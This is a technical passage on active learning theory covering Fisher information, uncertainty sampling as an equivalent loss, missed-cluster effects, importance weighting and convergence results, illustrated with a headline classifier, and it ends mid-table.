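*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that many selection scores built from gradients and Fisher information approximate BALD (the score based on disagreement between plausible models) or a similar quantity. For a logistic classifier whose plausible models differ only slightly, BALD is roughly ½*p*(1 − *p*)*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* across those models. If earlier labels have cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.05, BALD for an example at the boundary falls to a hundredth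 of its earlier value, while the example's entropy stays at 0.69.

### A second meaning of "informative"

When the label is already known, as in dataset pruning, people often call an example informative if it has a long gradient. For a two-class logistic classifier, the gradient (*p* − *y*)**x** has length (1 − *p*ᵧ)‖**x**‖, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the recorded label. For an input of length 1, the two measures compare as follows:

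| Probability of the recorded label, *p*ᵧ | Gradient length, 1 − *p*ᵧ | Fisher information, *p*ᵧ(1 − *p*ᵧ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Gradient length measures how strongly a training step on an example with a given label changes the parameters. Fisher information measures how much we should expect a label for the input to narrow down the parameters, before we know the label. A confidently wrong example has the longest gradient in the table and ties for the least Fisher information.

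The Fisher information is the average squared gradient length over the possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, just as entropy is the average cross-entropy loss under the same weights. If the model gives one of two classes a probability of 0.95, the squared gradient length is 0.05² for that label and 0.95² for the other. The Fisher information is therefore 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

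Fithian and Hastie use this link to shrink large labelled datasets. A rough "pilot" model first estimates *p* for every example. Their method then keeps each example with probability |*y* − *p*|, so it is more likely to keep examples with surprising labels. It fits a logistic model to the examples it kept and adds the pilot's parameters to the fitted ones, which corrects for the uneven selection.

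If 1,000 headlines each have a 0.05 probability of being "financial" and the pilot's estimate is right, about 50 are "financial". The method keeps each of these with probability 0.95 and each of the other 950 with probability 0.05, which leaves about 47.5 of each class, or 95 headlines in all. Among these, the two labels are equally likely, so each headline carries 0.25 units of information and the total is 23.75. The full 1,000 carried 47.5, so the method keeps half the information in under a tenth of the data.

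Fithian and Hastie prove that the variance of their estimate is exactly twice that of the full-data estimate whenever the dataset is large, the logistic model is correct, and the pilot is accurate and fitted to separate data. In very unbalanced datasets, keeping about three times as many examples brings the variance to within 20% of the full-data value.

Wang, Zhu and Ma (2017), in *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression*, derive the sampling probabilities that best reproduce the parameters a logistic model would learn from all the data. By one standard measure of variance, the best probabilities are proportional to |*y* − *p*|‖**x**‖, the gradient length. These probabilities depend on the full-data fit, so they estimate them from a small first sample.

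Both results support preferring examples with long gradients, but only with a correction afterwards. Wang and colleagues weight each selected example by the inverse of its probability of selection, so an example that was twice as likely to be selected counts half as much. Neither proof covers dataset pruning that keeps only the examples with the highest EL2N scores, because it makes no such correction.

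### How many labels the boundary saves

In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) use Fisher information to estimate the data efficiency of uncertainty sampling, which they define as the number of labels random selection needs to reach a given error rate divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. Their estimate depends on the error rate the classifier would approach with unlimited labels on randomly chosen examples.

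1. A label on the boundary carries 0.25 units of information, and a random label carries the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the data. If the inputs are otherwise alike, random selection needs 0.25 divided by that average times as many labels.
2. Let *q* be the probability of the less likely class. If the model is calibrated, *q* is the chance that its prediction is wrong, so the average of *q* is Err.
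3. For every example, *p*(1 − *p*) = *q*(1 − *q*). Since 1 − *q* lies between 0.5 and 1, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) lies between Err/2 and Err.
4. Dividing 0.25 by these limits gives a data efficiency between 1/(4 Err) and 1/(2 Err).

| Final error | Average information per random label | Labels saved by uncertainty sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.005 to 0.01 | 25 to 50 times fewer |
| 5% | 0.025 to 0.05 | 5 to 10 times fewer |
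| 10% | 0.05 to 0.10 | 2.5 to 5 times fewer |
| 25% | 0.125 to 0.25 | 1 to 2 times fewer |

When the final error is low, the classifier is already sure about most random examples, so labeling them adds little. When the final error is high, many random examples are almost as uncertain as those on the boundary, so selecting examples by uncertainty has little advantage over selecting them at random.

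More general theory points to the same relationship. Dasgupta explains that if the best possible classifier has error rate ν, and the goal is an error rate within ε of that, where ε is much smaller than ν, the number of labels needed grows as ν/ε² for random selection and as ν²/ε² for the best-understood active methods. Ignoring constants, these active methods need fewer labels by a factor of 1/ν. Bisection on clean labels is the extreme case, where ν is zero and this factor has no limit.

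The full proof makes several assumptions.

- **The algorithm** is a simplified version of uncertainty sampling. It trains on a random starting set and then selects the examples nearest to that first boundary, with a small share of random ones mixed in. It does not retrain between selections.
- **The model** is calibrated, and it is correct in a thin band around the boundary.
- **The inputs** are bounded, and some of them lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.
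- **The pool** grows faster than the label budget, while the starting set becomes a negligible share of the labels. One combination that satisfies this would give a budget of 1,000 labels a starting set of 32 and a pool of about 32,000.
- **The target error** is close to the final error, which means that the number of labels is large.

The upper limit of 1/(2 Err) also requires the data to be symmetric about the boundary, and an example's distance from the boundary to be independent of its position along it. Without these conditions, Mussmann and Liang prove only a lower limit of *s*/(4 Err), where *s* compares how widely the inputs spread along the boundary with how widely they spread elsewhere. If the boundary examples are bunched together, *s* is small, and their labels cannot determine the boundary's angle.

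#### The test on 21 datasets

To test the relationship, Mussmann and Liang downloaded 7,968 datasets from the public repository OpenML in August 2017. They kept those with at least 10,000 examples and fewer than 100 features, and removed synthetic data, duplicates and datasets on which logistic regression was barely better than always guessing the most common class. They reached a final set of 21 by dropping four more for unusual behaviour, including two on which uncertainty sampling beat training on all the data by at least one percentage point.

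Each run started with 100 randomly chosen labeled examples and continued to 1,000. The error of a classifier trained on the full training set served as an estimate of the final error. Data efficiency tended to be higher where this error was lower, and its correlation with the inverse of the error was 0.79 (Pearson) and 0.67 (Spearman). On every dataset with an error below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random selection.

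This is good evidence for the trend, though the rank correlation also allows for large effects from other differences between datasets. The choice of datasets also favours the theory, since every pool was at least ten times the budget. Mussmann and Liang suggest using uncertainty sampling if a pilot study indicates a final error below about 10%, or labelling at random until the test error falls below 10% and then switching.

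They also illustrate the effect with artificial data. Two equally common classes form round, bell-shaped clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −μ and +μ. With μ = 0.8, the clusters overlap heavily, and data efficiency never reached 1.1. With μ = 2.3, they barely overlap, and data efficiency exceeded 5 and kept rising.

For these clusters, the lowest possible error is 21% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, so the formula predicts data efficiencies of 1.2 to 2.4 in the first and 23 to 47 in the second. The measured efficiency is higher in the second case, as predicted, but the measured values are smaller than the formula predicts. The theorem guarantees its range only when the error is close to its final value, and a realistic budget may run out well before then.

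### Neural networks, finite pools and misspecified models

The output layer of a neural network classifier is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. If those features stayed fixed, the argument above would apply to the output layer. But training changes the features too, and the proof does not cover this. Mussmann and Liang think the relationship may still hold, and cite results that Geifman and El-Yaniv obtained with deep networks in 2017:

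| Dataset | Error | Measured data efficiency | 1/(4 Err) to 1/(2 Err) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1% | 6 | 25 to 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2 | 2.5 to 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 1 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The saving shrinks as the error rises, as expected. On the two easier datasets, the saving is again smaller than the formula predicts, but the formula is for two classes and these datasets have ten or more.

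Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, tested the value of boundary examples more directly. They trained a 12-layer network on 30,000 MNIST digits. For each digit, they searched for the smallest change that would put it on the boundary with another class. They then trained new networks on 9,463 of the digits, chosen in three ways:

| Training images | Test accuracy |
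| --- | --- |
| 9,463 nearest the boundary | 97.9% |
| 9,463 at random (average of 50 trials) | 96.2% |
| 9,463 farthest from the boundary | 90.6% |

The nearest images did almost as well as the full 30,000, which gave 98.0%. This is a result about pruning, since the network that located the boundary had already trained on all 30,000 labels. The experiment also used a different measure of closeness from uncertainty sampling. In logistic regression, the distance from the boundary fixes the probability, so the nearest examples are also the least certain. In this network, images near the boundary could still get confident predictions. Almost all of its mistakes were close to the boundary, yet more than 73% of the mistakes had a predicted probability of at least 0.8, so selecting by probability would have passed over many of those images.

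A finite pool limits the saving for any kind of model. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 headlines in a pool have probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. If the model's probabilities stayed the same, uncertainty sampling would select those 500 first, and every later label would provide less than 0.21 units of information. If the budget covered the whole pool, uncertainty sampling and random selection would end with the same training set. Some pools have few examples near the boundary. In high-dimensional data, uncertainty sampling can even do worse than random selection, as a later section explains.

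The argument also assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, at least near the boundary. When it cannot, changing the mix of training examples can change what the model learns, however many labels it has. Fithian and Hastie show this with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the logistic model allows only one oatmeal effect for both groups. When the model is trained on a large random sample, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4.0. When it is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, with the usual correction for that balance, the estimate is 0.44. Fisher information measures how precisely a sample determines the model's parameters, and both samples can determine them precisely even though oatmeal raises the estimated odds in one and lowers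 them in the other.

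## The objective that uncertainty sampling optimises

In the oatmeal example, changing the mix of training examples changed what the model learned. Uncertainty sampling changes the mix in every round. Training still uses the usual loss on each selected example, but the average gradient no longer represents the whole population, so the parameters can settle somewhere other than the minimum of the average loss over that population.

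### The equivalent loss

*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (Liu and Li, 2023, revised 2026) works out what the parameters minimise instead. Examples arrive in a stream, and the method selects each with probability *U*, which is higher when the model is less certain.

1. If the method selects an example, training moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is the step size. Otherwise the parameters stay where they are.
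2. The average of these two outcomes is a step of −η*U*∇ℓ.
3. If some function has the gradient *U*∇ℓ, the average step is an ordinary gradient step on that function.

Liu and Li call this function the equivalent loss. Suppose *U* is the least-confidence score, 1 − *p*₁. For two classes, the scores then work out as follows, with gradients taken with respect to the difference between the logits:

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Gradient length | Chance of selection | Average gradient length | Equivalent loss |
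| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

The confidently wrong example has the largest gradient, but uncertainty sampling rarely selects it. On average, it therefore moves the parameters only a fifth as far as the example on the boundary. Unlike cross-entropy, the equivalent loss never exceeds 0.69.

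A threshold rule makes the change easier to see. It selects an example whenever the logits differ by at most γ, and never otherwise. Always taking the most uncertain example in a pool amounts to a threshold rule whose γ changes over time. Let *s* be the logit of the recorded class minus the other logit, so that *s* is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−*s*)). Inside the band, *U* is 1 and the slope of the loss stays the same. Outside it, *U* is 0 and the slope disappears. Joining the pieces gives the equivalent loss:

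- log(1 + e^γ) if *s* ≤ −γ
- log(1 + e^(−*s*)) if −γ < *s* < γ
- log(1 + e^(−γ)) if *s* ≥ γ

With γ = 1.5, the rule selects headlines with probabilities between 0.18 and 0.82. For the three original headlines, the two losses are:

| Headline | Recorded label | *s* | Cross-entropy | Equivalent loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank holds savings bond rate | financial | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | either | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
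| Judge denies bond to suspect | financial (wrong) | −3 | 3.05 | 1.70 |

If the last headline's *s* fell from −3 to −10, its cross-entropy would rise to 10, but its equivalent loss would still be 1.70, because all mistakes beyond the band have the same equivalent loss.

With three or more classes, an equivalent loss may not exist. Liu and Li prove that it exists only if *U* stays constant whenever a change in the parameters leaves the example's loss the same. Entropy doesn't meet this condition. If the recorded label has a probability of 0.4, the cross-entropy is 0.92 however the model divides the other 0.6. But the entropy is 0.85 if the other two classes have 0.55 and 0.05, and 1.09 if they have 0.3 each. Selecting by entropy still changes the direction of training in such cases, but the change isn't equivalent to minimising any single loss.

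### Correct predictions, but a harder search

The equivalent loss has the same best prediction as cross-entropy. Suppose a share *p* of the headlines with a particular input are "financial", and the model gives that class a probability of *q*. The slope of the average cross-entropy with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p*, zero at *p* and positive above it. Selection multiplies this slope by *U*. Since *U* depends on *q* and not on the label, the signs stay the same, and the best prediction is still *q* = *p*.

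With a threshold, the slope is zero outside the band. If *p* is 0.95 and γ is 1.5, all predictions above 0.82 are equally good, so the classifier learns the right class but not its probability.

This argument treats each input separately. But a model with few parameters cannot adjust one prediction without changing others, so fitting it means trading off accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others. Selection changes how much weight each input gets in that trade-off.

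It can also make the best compromise harder to find. Cross-entropy for a logistic classifier is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as *s* increases, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Under the threshold rule with γ = 1.5, the slope is 0 to the left of the band and drops to −0.82 just inside it, so the equivalent loss is not convex.

In general, the curvature of the equivalent loss is *U*′ℓ′ + *U*ℓ″, where primes mark derivatives with respect to *s*. The second term is the original curvature, scaled down. The first term comes from selection, and it is negative for misclassified examples because moving them towards the boundary lowers their loss but raises their chance of selection.

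Some losses are curved enough for their equivalent loss to stay convex. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *s*)², is common in support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to find a boundary with a wide gap on both sides. With a selection probability of 1/(1 + μ|*s*|), its equivalent loss is convex if μ is at most 1. The plain hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *s*), is made of straight lines and has no curvature. Liu and Li prove that any selection probability that falls with distance from the boundary makes its equivalent loss non-convex.

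### Following the error rate

The threshold loss above looks like a blurred step, high for wrong predictions and low for right ones, with a slope in between. If the step were sharp, the loss would count mistakes. Mussmann and Liang (2018) show in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* that when the band around the boundary is narrow, uncertainty sampling approximately follows the gradient of the error rate.

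Ordinary training cannot directly minimise the number of errors on a fixed training set. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted class the same, so the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere. Over a whole population with smoothly spread inputs, however, the error rate changes gradually as the decision boundary moves.

To see why boundary examples reveal this change, suppose 70% of the headlines along one stretch of the boundary are "financial". Each headline has a gradient of length 0.5 that pulls the prediction towards its own label, so the average pull towards "financial" is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the boundary moves so that a thin strip of these headlines switches from "other" to "financial", 70% of the strip becomes correct and 30% becomes wrong, a net gain of 40%. The pull and the gain are both proportional to the difference between the two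 shares, here 0.7 − 0.3, and this holds for every stretch of the boundary.

The proof covers a method that starts with random labelled examples, accepts each later example with a probability that depends on its distance from the boundary, and retrains on all the labelled data after each new label.

1. The previous parameters minimised the loss on the earlier examples, so the gradient on those examples is zero there. Only the new example contributes a gradient.
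2. Retraining therefore moves the parameters by −*P*⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the new example's gradient and the matrix *P* describes the curvature of the total loss. This is what "preconditioned" means in the title. The matrix rescales and turns the step.
3. Averaged over the examples the method might accept, ∇ℓ is a positive number times the gradient of a smoothed error rate, in which a ramp across the band replaces the jump from right to wrong.

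As the band narrows, the smoothed error rate approaches the true one. With random selection, the same steps lead to the average of the ordinary loss.

The third step requires several conditions:

- The loss is exactly a straight line near the boundary. This is true of a smoothed hinge loss but not of the logistic loss, which adds an error that vanishes as the band narrows.
- The acceptance probability is the same at equal distances on both sides, is zero beyond some distance, and has no jumps. A hard cut-off meets this condition only approximately.
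- The inputs are bounded, the model's score varies smoothly, and some examples fall inside the band.

Mussmann and Liang also prove that the average step lowers the smoothed error rate, except where its gradient is already close to zero. The result requires a penalty on large parameters that grows at least as fast as *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the label budget. To keep the penalty from outweighing the data, the starting set has to grow at about the same rate. Constants aside, that means a starting set of 100 for a budget of 1,000 labels and 10,000 for a budget of a million.

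If the parameters stay bounded, the gradient of the smoothed error rate tends to zero as the budget grows, though this may happen at a poor local minimum. No practical method can guarantee the best boundary in general, because finding a linear classifier that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard, even when one with almost no training errors exists. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

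The difference between the two objectives matters most when the model cannot represent the true probabilities. If a logistic model can represent them, the parameters that minimise its loss also locally minimise the error rate. The label-saving theorem in the previous section relies on a similar assumption.

### The starting set and where a run ends

Mussmann and Liang illustrate the local minima with four round clusters of points. The positive clusters are on the left, with 20% of the data, and on the right, with 30%. The negative ones are at the bottom, with 40%, and at the top, with 10%. A straight boundary can separate one cluster from the other three, but then it misclassifies the cluster opposite:

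| Cluster the boundary cuts off | Cluster it misclassifies | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | Top | about 10% |
| Right | Left | about 20% |
| Left | Right | about 30% |
| Top | Bottom | about 40% |

Each of these boundaries is a local minimum of the error rate. Training on random examples with the logistic loss gives an error of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from one labelled point of each class and, depending on which two points these were, ended at any of the four minima. Runs that reached 10% error did better than training on all the data, but runs that reached 40% stayed there, because the misclassified bottom cluster is far from the boundary and the method never selects points from it.

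Liu and Li reran this example with ten million points and a selection probability based on the model's predicted probabilities. Uncertainty sampling ended at the boundary that minimises the equivalent loss rather than the original loss. This supports their derivation, but the experiment used only two dimensions and a very small step size.

The same mechanism may explain why classifiers trained on Lewis and Gale's selected headlines often outperformed those trained on the full set. Lewis and Gale attributed this to feature selection, but their 1994 results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

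To see how often selection beats the full data, Mussmann and Liang ran logistic regression on 22 datasets from OpenML. They reduced each to 7,000 training and 3,000 test examples, and tried 13 starting-set sizes: the powers of two from 2 to 4,096, and then 7,000. Ten runs for each combination made 2,860 runs. A run continued until no example qualified for selection or the method had chosen the same one more than ten times, so the experiment measured where runs end and not how quickly they learn. (A later section covers benchmarks with small budgets.)

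Some runs ended with a lower error than training on the full dataset. On most datasets and for most starting-set sizes, though, the average error was higher than with random selection. Larger starting sets reduced the average error and the spread between runs. The theory predicts this, because random starting sets vary less as they grow, so more runs begin near a good minimum. But the two largest sizes were more than half the training set, which left few labels to save.

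These results are evidence against the common practice of starting with one example per class, which Yang and Loog followed in their benchmark. The results don't show which starting size is best. A large starting set protects against bad minima, but it leaves fewer labels for the method to use near the boundary.

### Missed clusters

A poor starting set can leave a whole group of examples undiscovered. Mussmann and Liang trace the name "missed cluster effect" to Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give a simple example in which a classifier has to place one threshold on a line. In terms of headlines, everything to the right of the threshold is "financial", and the data fall into four groups:

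| Group, from left to right | Share of data | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45% | other |
| Second | 5% | financial |
| Third | 5% | other in the left half, financial in the right half |
| Fourth | 45% | financial |

A small random starting set will probably contain only headlines from the first and fourth groups. The initial threshold then falls about midway between them, in the third group. The method selects headlines there, finds the point where the labels change, and keeps selecting around it. It never selects anything from the second group, because the model confidently predicts "other" for all of it. The final error is 5%. A threshold between the first and second groups would misclassify only half of the third, for an error of 2.5%.

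The method has found a local minimum, where moving the threshold slightly in either direction increases the error, so even unlimited labels wouldn't get it out. A larger starting set makes the problem less likely. A random set of 10 misses the second group 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a set of 50 and 0.6% for a set of 100. Rarer groups need far larger sets. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more places for a group to go unnoticed.

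Schütze and colleagues give evidence that no general and efficient method can reduce this bias and correctly identify which classes the model has learned, but they describe situations where active learning still succeeds. Later methods deal with the bias in different ways, each with some drawback.

One way is to judge confidence by all the classifiers that might still be the best, as A² does, rather than by one. In the four-group example, if the first labels come only from the outer groups, these classifiers include every threshold between those two groups. Some of the thresholds label the second group "financial" and others label it "other", so the method asks for labels there. Dasgupta describes a version that also trains on the examples where all the remaining classifiers agree, using the agreed label, so that the training inputs have the same distribution as the original data. But such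 methods also request labels for examples that are only slightly informative, since any disagreement triggers a request.

Dasgupta and Hsu's solution starts by grouping the unlabelled data into a tree of clusters. It labels random examples from each cluster, splits clusters that turn out to be mixed, and samples less from those that look pure. Finally, it gives every example the most common label in its cluster. If the data divide into *m* nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to *m*. The method does not reduce the number of labels needed if the clusters have little to do with the classes.

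### Importance weighting

The inverse-probability weights, or importance weights, that Wang and colleagues used also correct the average gradient here, which becomes *U* × (1/*U*) × ∇ℓ = ∇ℓ, so training again minimises the original loss. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) used this principle in a method for two-class problems in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. They proved that the method approaches the best available classifier as the data grow, and gave limits on the number of labels it needs.

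*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction can be exact because the method sets the selection probabilities, so they are known. But a strict threshold gives the missed group no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for that. Small probabilities are also a problem, because an example with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times, and a few such examples can dominate the result. Beygelzimer and colleagues obtain their limits by controlling the variance that these large weights cause.

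Pools need a different formula, because the method removes each example once it has a label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the following weight for the *m*th selected example, where *N* is the size of the pool, *M* is the number of labels and *q* is the probability with which the method chose that example:

1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

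If every remaining example has the same chance of being chosen, all the weights are 1. With a pool of 1,000 examples and 100 labels, the first example chosen gets a weight of 0.19 if its probability was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.1 if it was a tenth of the uniform probability. Every example must have some chance of being chosen. A method that normally takes the highest-scoring example can ensure this by choosing at random a small fraction of the time.

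In their experiments, the correction clearly helped linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks. They trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters on a version of MNIST with unbalanced classes and noisy labels, choosing examples by a randomised form of BALD. Test loss and accuracy were both slightly worse with the correction's weights than without them.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Selecting hard examples biases the estimate upward. Correcting only the second error leaves nothing to offset the first. In linear regression there was little overfitting, so the correction helped. Their measurements of both errors fit this account, but the networks and datasets were small, so the results are weak evidence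 about large models.

### When the method converges

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, prove that a version of uncertainty sampling avoids local minima and finds a good linear classifier from any starting point. The proof requires that the inputs are bounded and that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a gap on both sides. This version selects each example with probability 1/(1 + μ|*d*|), where *d* is the classifier's score for the example, and takes a gradient step on the squared hinge loss. The expected error rate is then at most a constant times 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples seen, including those without labels.

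Neither the four clusters nor the four groups on a line meet the separation condition. The selection rule also matters because its probability of choosing an example never reaches zero, so a distant group still receives occasional labels. With noisy data, the guarantee can weaken by a term proportional to the noise rate.

The theorem does not give the number of labels the method saves. In a simulation with 200,000 separable examples and μ = 4, the method used about 40,000 labels and reached almost the same test accuracy as training on every label.

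Liu and Li derive an upper bound on how far the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one, for smooth selection rules that keep the equivalent loss convex. If the average selection probability is a fifth of the maximum, this bound is about half the bound for random selection with the same expected number of labels. They assume that the model can represent the best predictor, so the result doesn't cover the four-cluster example. A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error rate.

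#### Sampling by loss

Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms*, study selection by loss, which favours examples the model gets wrong. For perfectly separated classes and the squared hinge loss, they again prove an upper bound on the expected loss proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples seen. They also show that the expected number of labels need grow no faster than √*n*, so seeing four times as many examples at most doubles the bound on labels. The bound on the loss is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the number of labels used.

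Active learning has to estimate the loss before it has the label, and the theory assumes estimates that are right on average.

When no boundary separates the classes, selection by loss has a very different equivalent loss from uncertainty sampling. If π(ℓ) is the chance of selecting an example with loss ℓ, the average gradient is π(ℓ)∇ℓ, which is the gradient of the integral of π. Choosing examples with probability ℓ, capped at 1, therefore minimises ½ℓ² for losses up to 1 and ℓ − ½ above that.

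For example, suppose classifier A has a loss of 0.03 on 19 headlines and 3.05 on a mislabelled one, while classifier B has a loss of 0.40 on all 20. The average losses are:

| Objective | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | **0.18** | 0.40 |
| Equivalent loss, threshold rule with γ = 1.5 | **0.28** | 0.40 |
| Equivalent loss, selection by loss | 0.13 | **0.08** |

Cross-entropy and the threshold rule favour A (lower values in bold), but selection by loss favours B because the single bad label outweighs the 19 good predictions.

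For general convex losses, Haimovich and colleagues prove a slower rate. If an example's chance of selection equals the probability the model gives to the wrong class, the slowest-shrinking term in their bound falls as *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. The rest of the bound depends on the minimum of the equivalent loss, which may differ from that of the original loss.

They also propose Adaptive-Weight Sampling, which divides each step by the selection probability, as in importance weighting. The average step size then follows a standard rule based on the ratio of the loss to the squared gradient length. The method restores the 1/*n* rate for smooth convex losses, apart from a constant that remains if no single set of parameters fits every example. The guarantee covers some uncertainty-based selection rules as well as loss-based ones.

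In experiments on six datasets, selecting examples by loss with a fixed step size led to faster learning than random selection on five, and the adaptive version was faster still in most cases. Replacing the true losses with estimates from a separate model, retrained as labels arrived, made little difference. All six tests used logistic regression and a single pass through the data.

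## Why scores change from one checkpoint to the next

Uncertainty sampling computes each example's score from the current model's logits, and every training step changes those logits. Some of the change lasts because the model is learning, but some is jitter that later steps reverse.

### How a step on one example shifts another's logit

In the original headline classifier, *d* = **w**·**x** is the "financial" logit minus the other, and **x** is (*m*, *c*, 1). Suppose training takes one step on a headline *u*, with *y* = 1 if its label is "financial" and 0 if not. The effect on a different headline *o* follows in three steps:

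1. The gradient of the loss on *u* is (*p*ᵤ − *y*ᵤ)**x**ᵤ, as derived earlier.
2. With a step size of η, the parameters move by η(*y*ᵤ − *p*ᵤ)**x**ᵤ.
3. Since *d*ₒ is **w**·**x**ₒ, it moves by η × (*y*ᵤ − *p*ᵤ) × (**x**ᵤ·**x**ₒ).

The shift is therefore the step size, times the model's error on the training example, times the similarity of the two inputs. With a step size of 0.1, a single step on each of these headlines has the following effect on the trader headline, which starts at *d* = 0:

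| Headline in the training step | Label | Error | Similarity | Shift in the trader headline's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank holds savings bond rate | financial | 0.03 | 7 | 0.02 |
| Judge denies bond to suspect | other | −0.05 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Judge denies bond to suspect | financial (wrong) | 0.95 | 5 | 0.48 |
| The trader headline itself | financial | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 |

A training step on the mislabelled bail headline raises the trader headline's probability of "financial" from 0.50 to 0.62, a slightly larger change than a step on the trader headline itself produces.

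For a neural network, the gradient of *d* with respect to all the parameters takes the place of **x**, so two examples are similar if they would change the parameters in similar directions. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) derives the version for any number of classes. The result is now approximate, with an error that grows with the square of the step size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on this work, calls such analysis "physics-like" because it aims for useful approximations rather than guarantees.

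The table of similarities between all pairs of examples is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this kernel depends on the current parameters. It hardly changes during training in very wide networks, but it can change a lot in ordinary ones, so two headlines that barely affect each other at one checkpoint may affect each other strongly at a later one.

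The error factor also changes. An example the model gets right with a logit gap of 2 has an error of 0.12, but at a gap of 5 the error is 0.007. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) analyses a model that learns from another model's labels, and finds that late in training almost all of the gradient comes from a thin and shrinking layer of examples around the decision boundary. With real labels, mislabelled examples can also keep large errors. Late shifts therefore come mostly from a small number of difficult examples.

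### Batches, step size and augmentation

Training usually averages the gradient over a small random batch, so the shift in a headline's logit depends on which other headlines are in the batch. Suppose 1% of the training headlines closely resemble the trader headline. A random batch of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. If half of these similar headlines are labeled "financial" and half "other", successive batches can push the logit in opposite directions, and its sign may differ between checkpoints saved a few batches apart.

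Each of these shifts grows in proportion to the step size (or learning rate). Augmentation randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters each image whenever training uses it. This changes both the error and the similarity, so even the same batch would not have the same effect twice. If the method scores the altered images, the input also differs from one score to the next.

Scores can also change when training does not use random batches. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained image classifiers using the gradient of the whole training set at every step. In CIFAR-10, a blue sky usually means a plane, but some pictures of other things also have one. One step raised the probability of "plane" for every image with sky, and the next step lowered it again. The loss on planes with sky therefore fell when the loss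 on other objects with sky rose, and then the reverse happened. Rosenfeld and Risteski picked out such groups by eye from the images with the largest changes in loss, so their results do not show how common the effect is across a dataset. They found the same pattern in several kinds of network, and also when they trained with random batches.

The alternation happens because the steps are too long for a steep direction of the loss. If the loss along that direction is ½*ax*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*a*. With η = 0.1 and *a* = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step moves the parameters to the other side of the minimum and halves their distance from it. If *a* rises to 21, the factor is −1.1, and each jump is larger than the last.

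Predictions can flip from right to wrong even when training steps are small. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) trained a small network on 1,000 images of house numbers, using the full training set at each step and a step size of 0.0005. The total loss fell steadily, but some correct predictions still became wrong. For many images, the gradient pointed against the average gradient, so a step that lowered the total loss raised the loss on those images. Adjusting each step to avoid raising the loss on any image prevented many of the flips, but not all.

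Some flips remained because an image's loss can fall while its prediction becomes wrong. For example, if the correct class's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42 while another class's rises from 0.39 to 0.45, cross-entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.87, but the model now predicts the other class.

### How a logit shift changes each score

The same shift can have a large effect on one score and none on another. With two classes, let *z* be the logit of the recorded label minus the other logit, so that the label's probability is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). For an example on the boundary, a shift of 1 in either direction has these effects:

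| Score | *z* = −1 | *z* = 0 | *z* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
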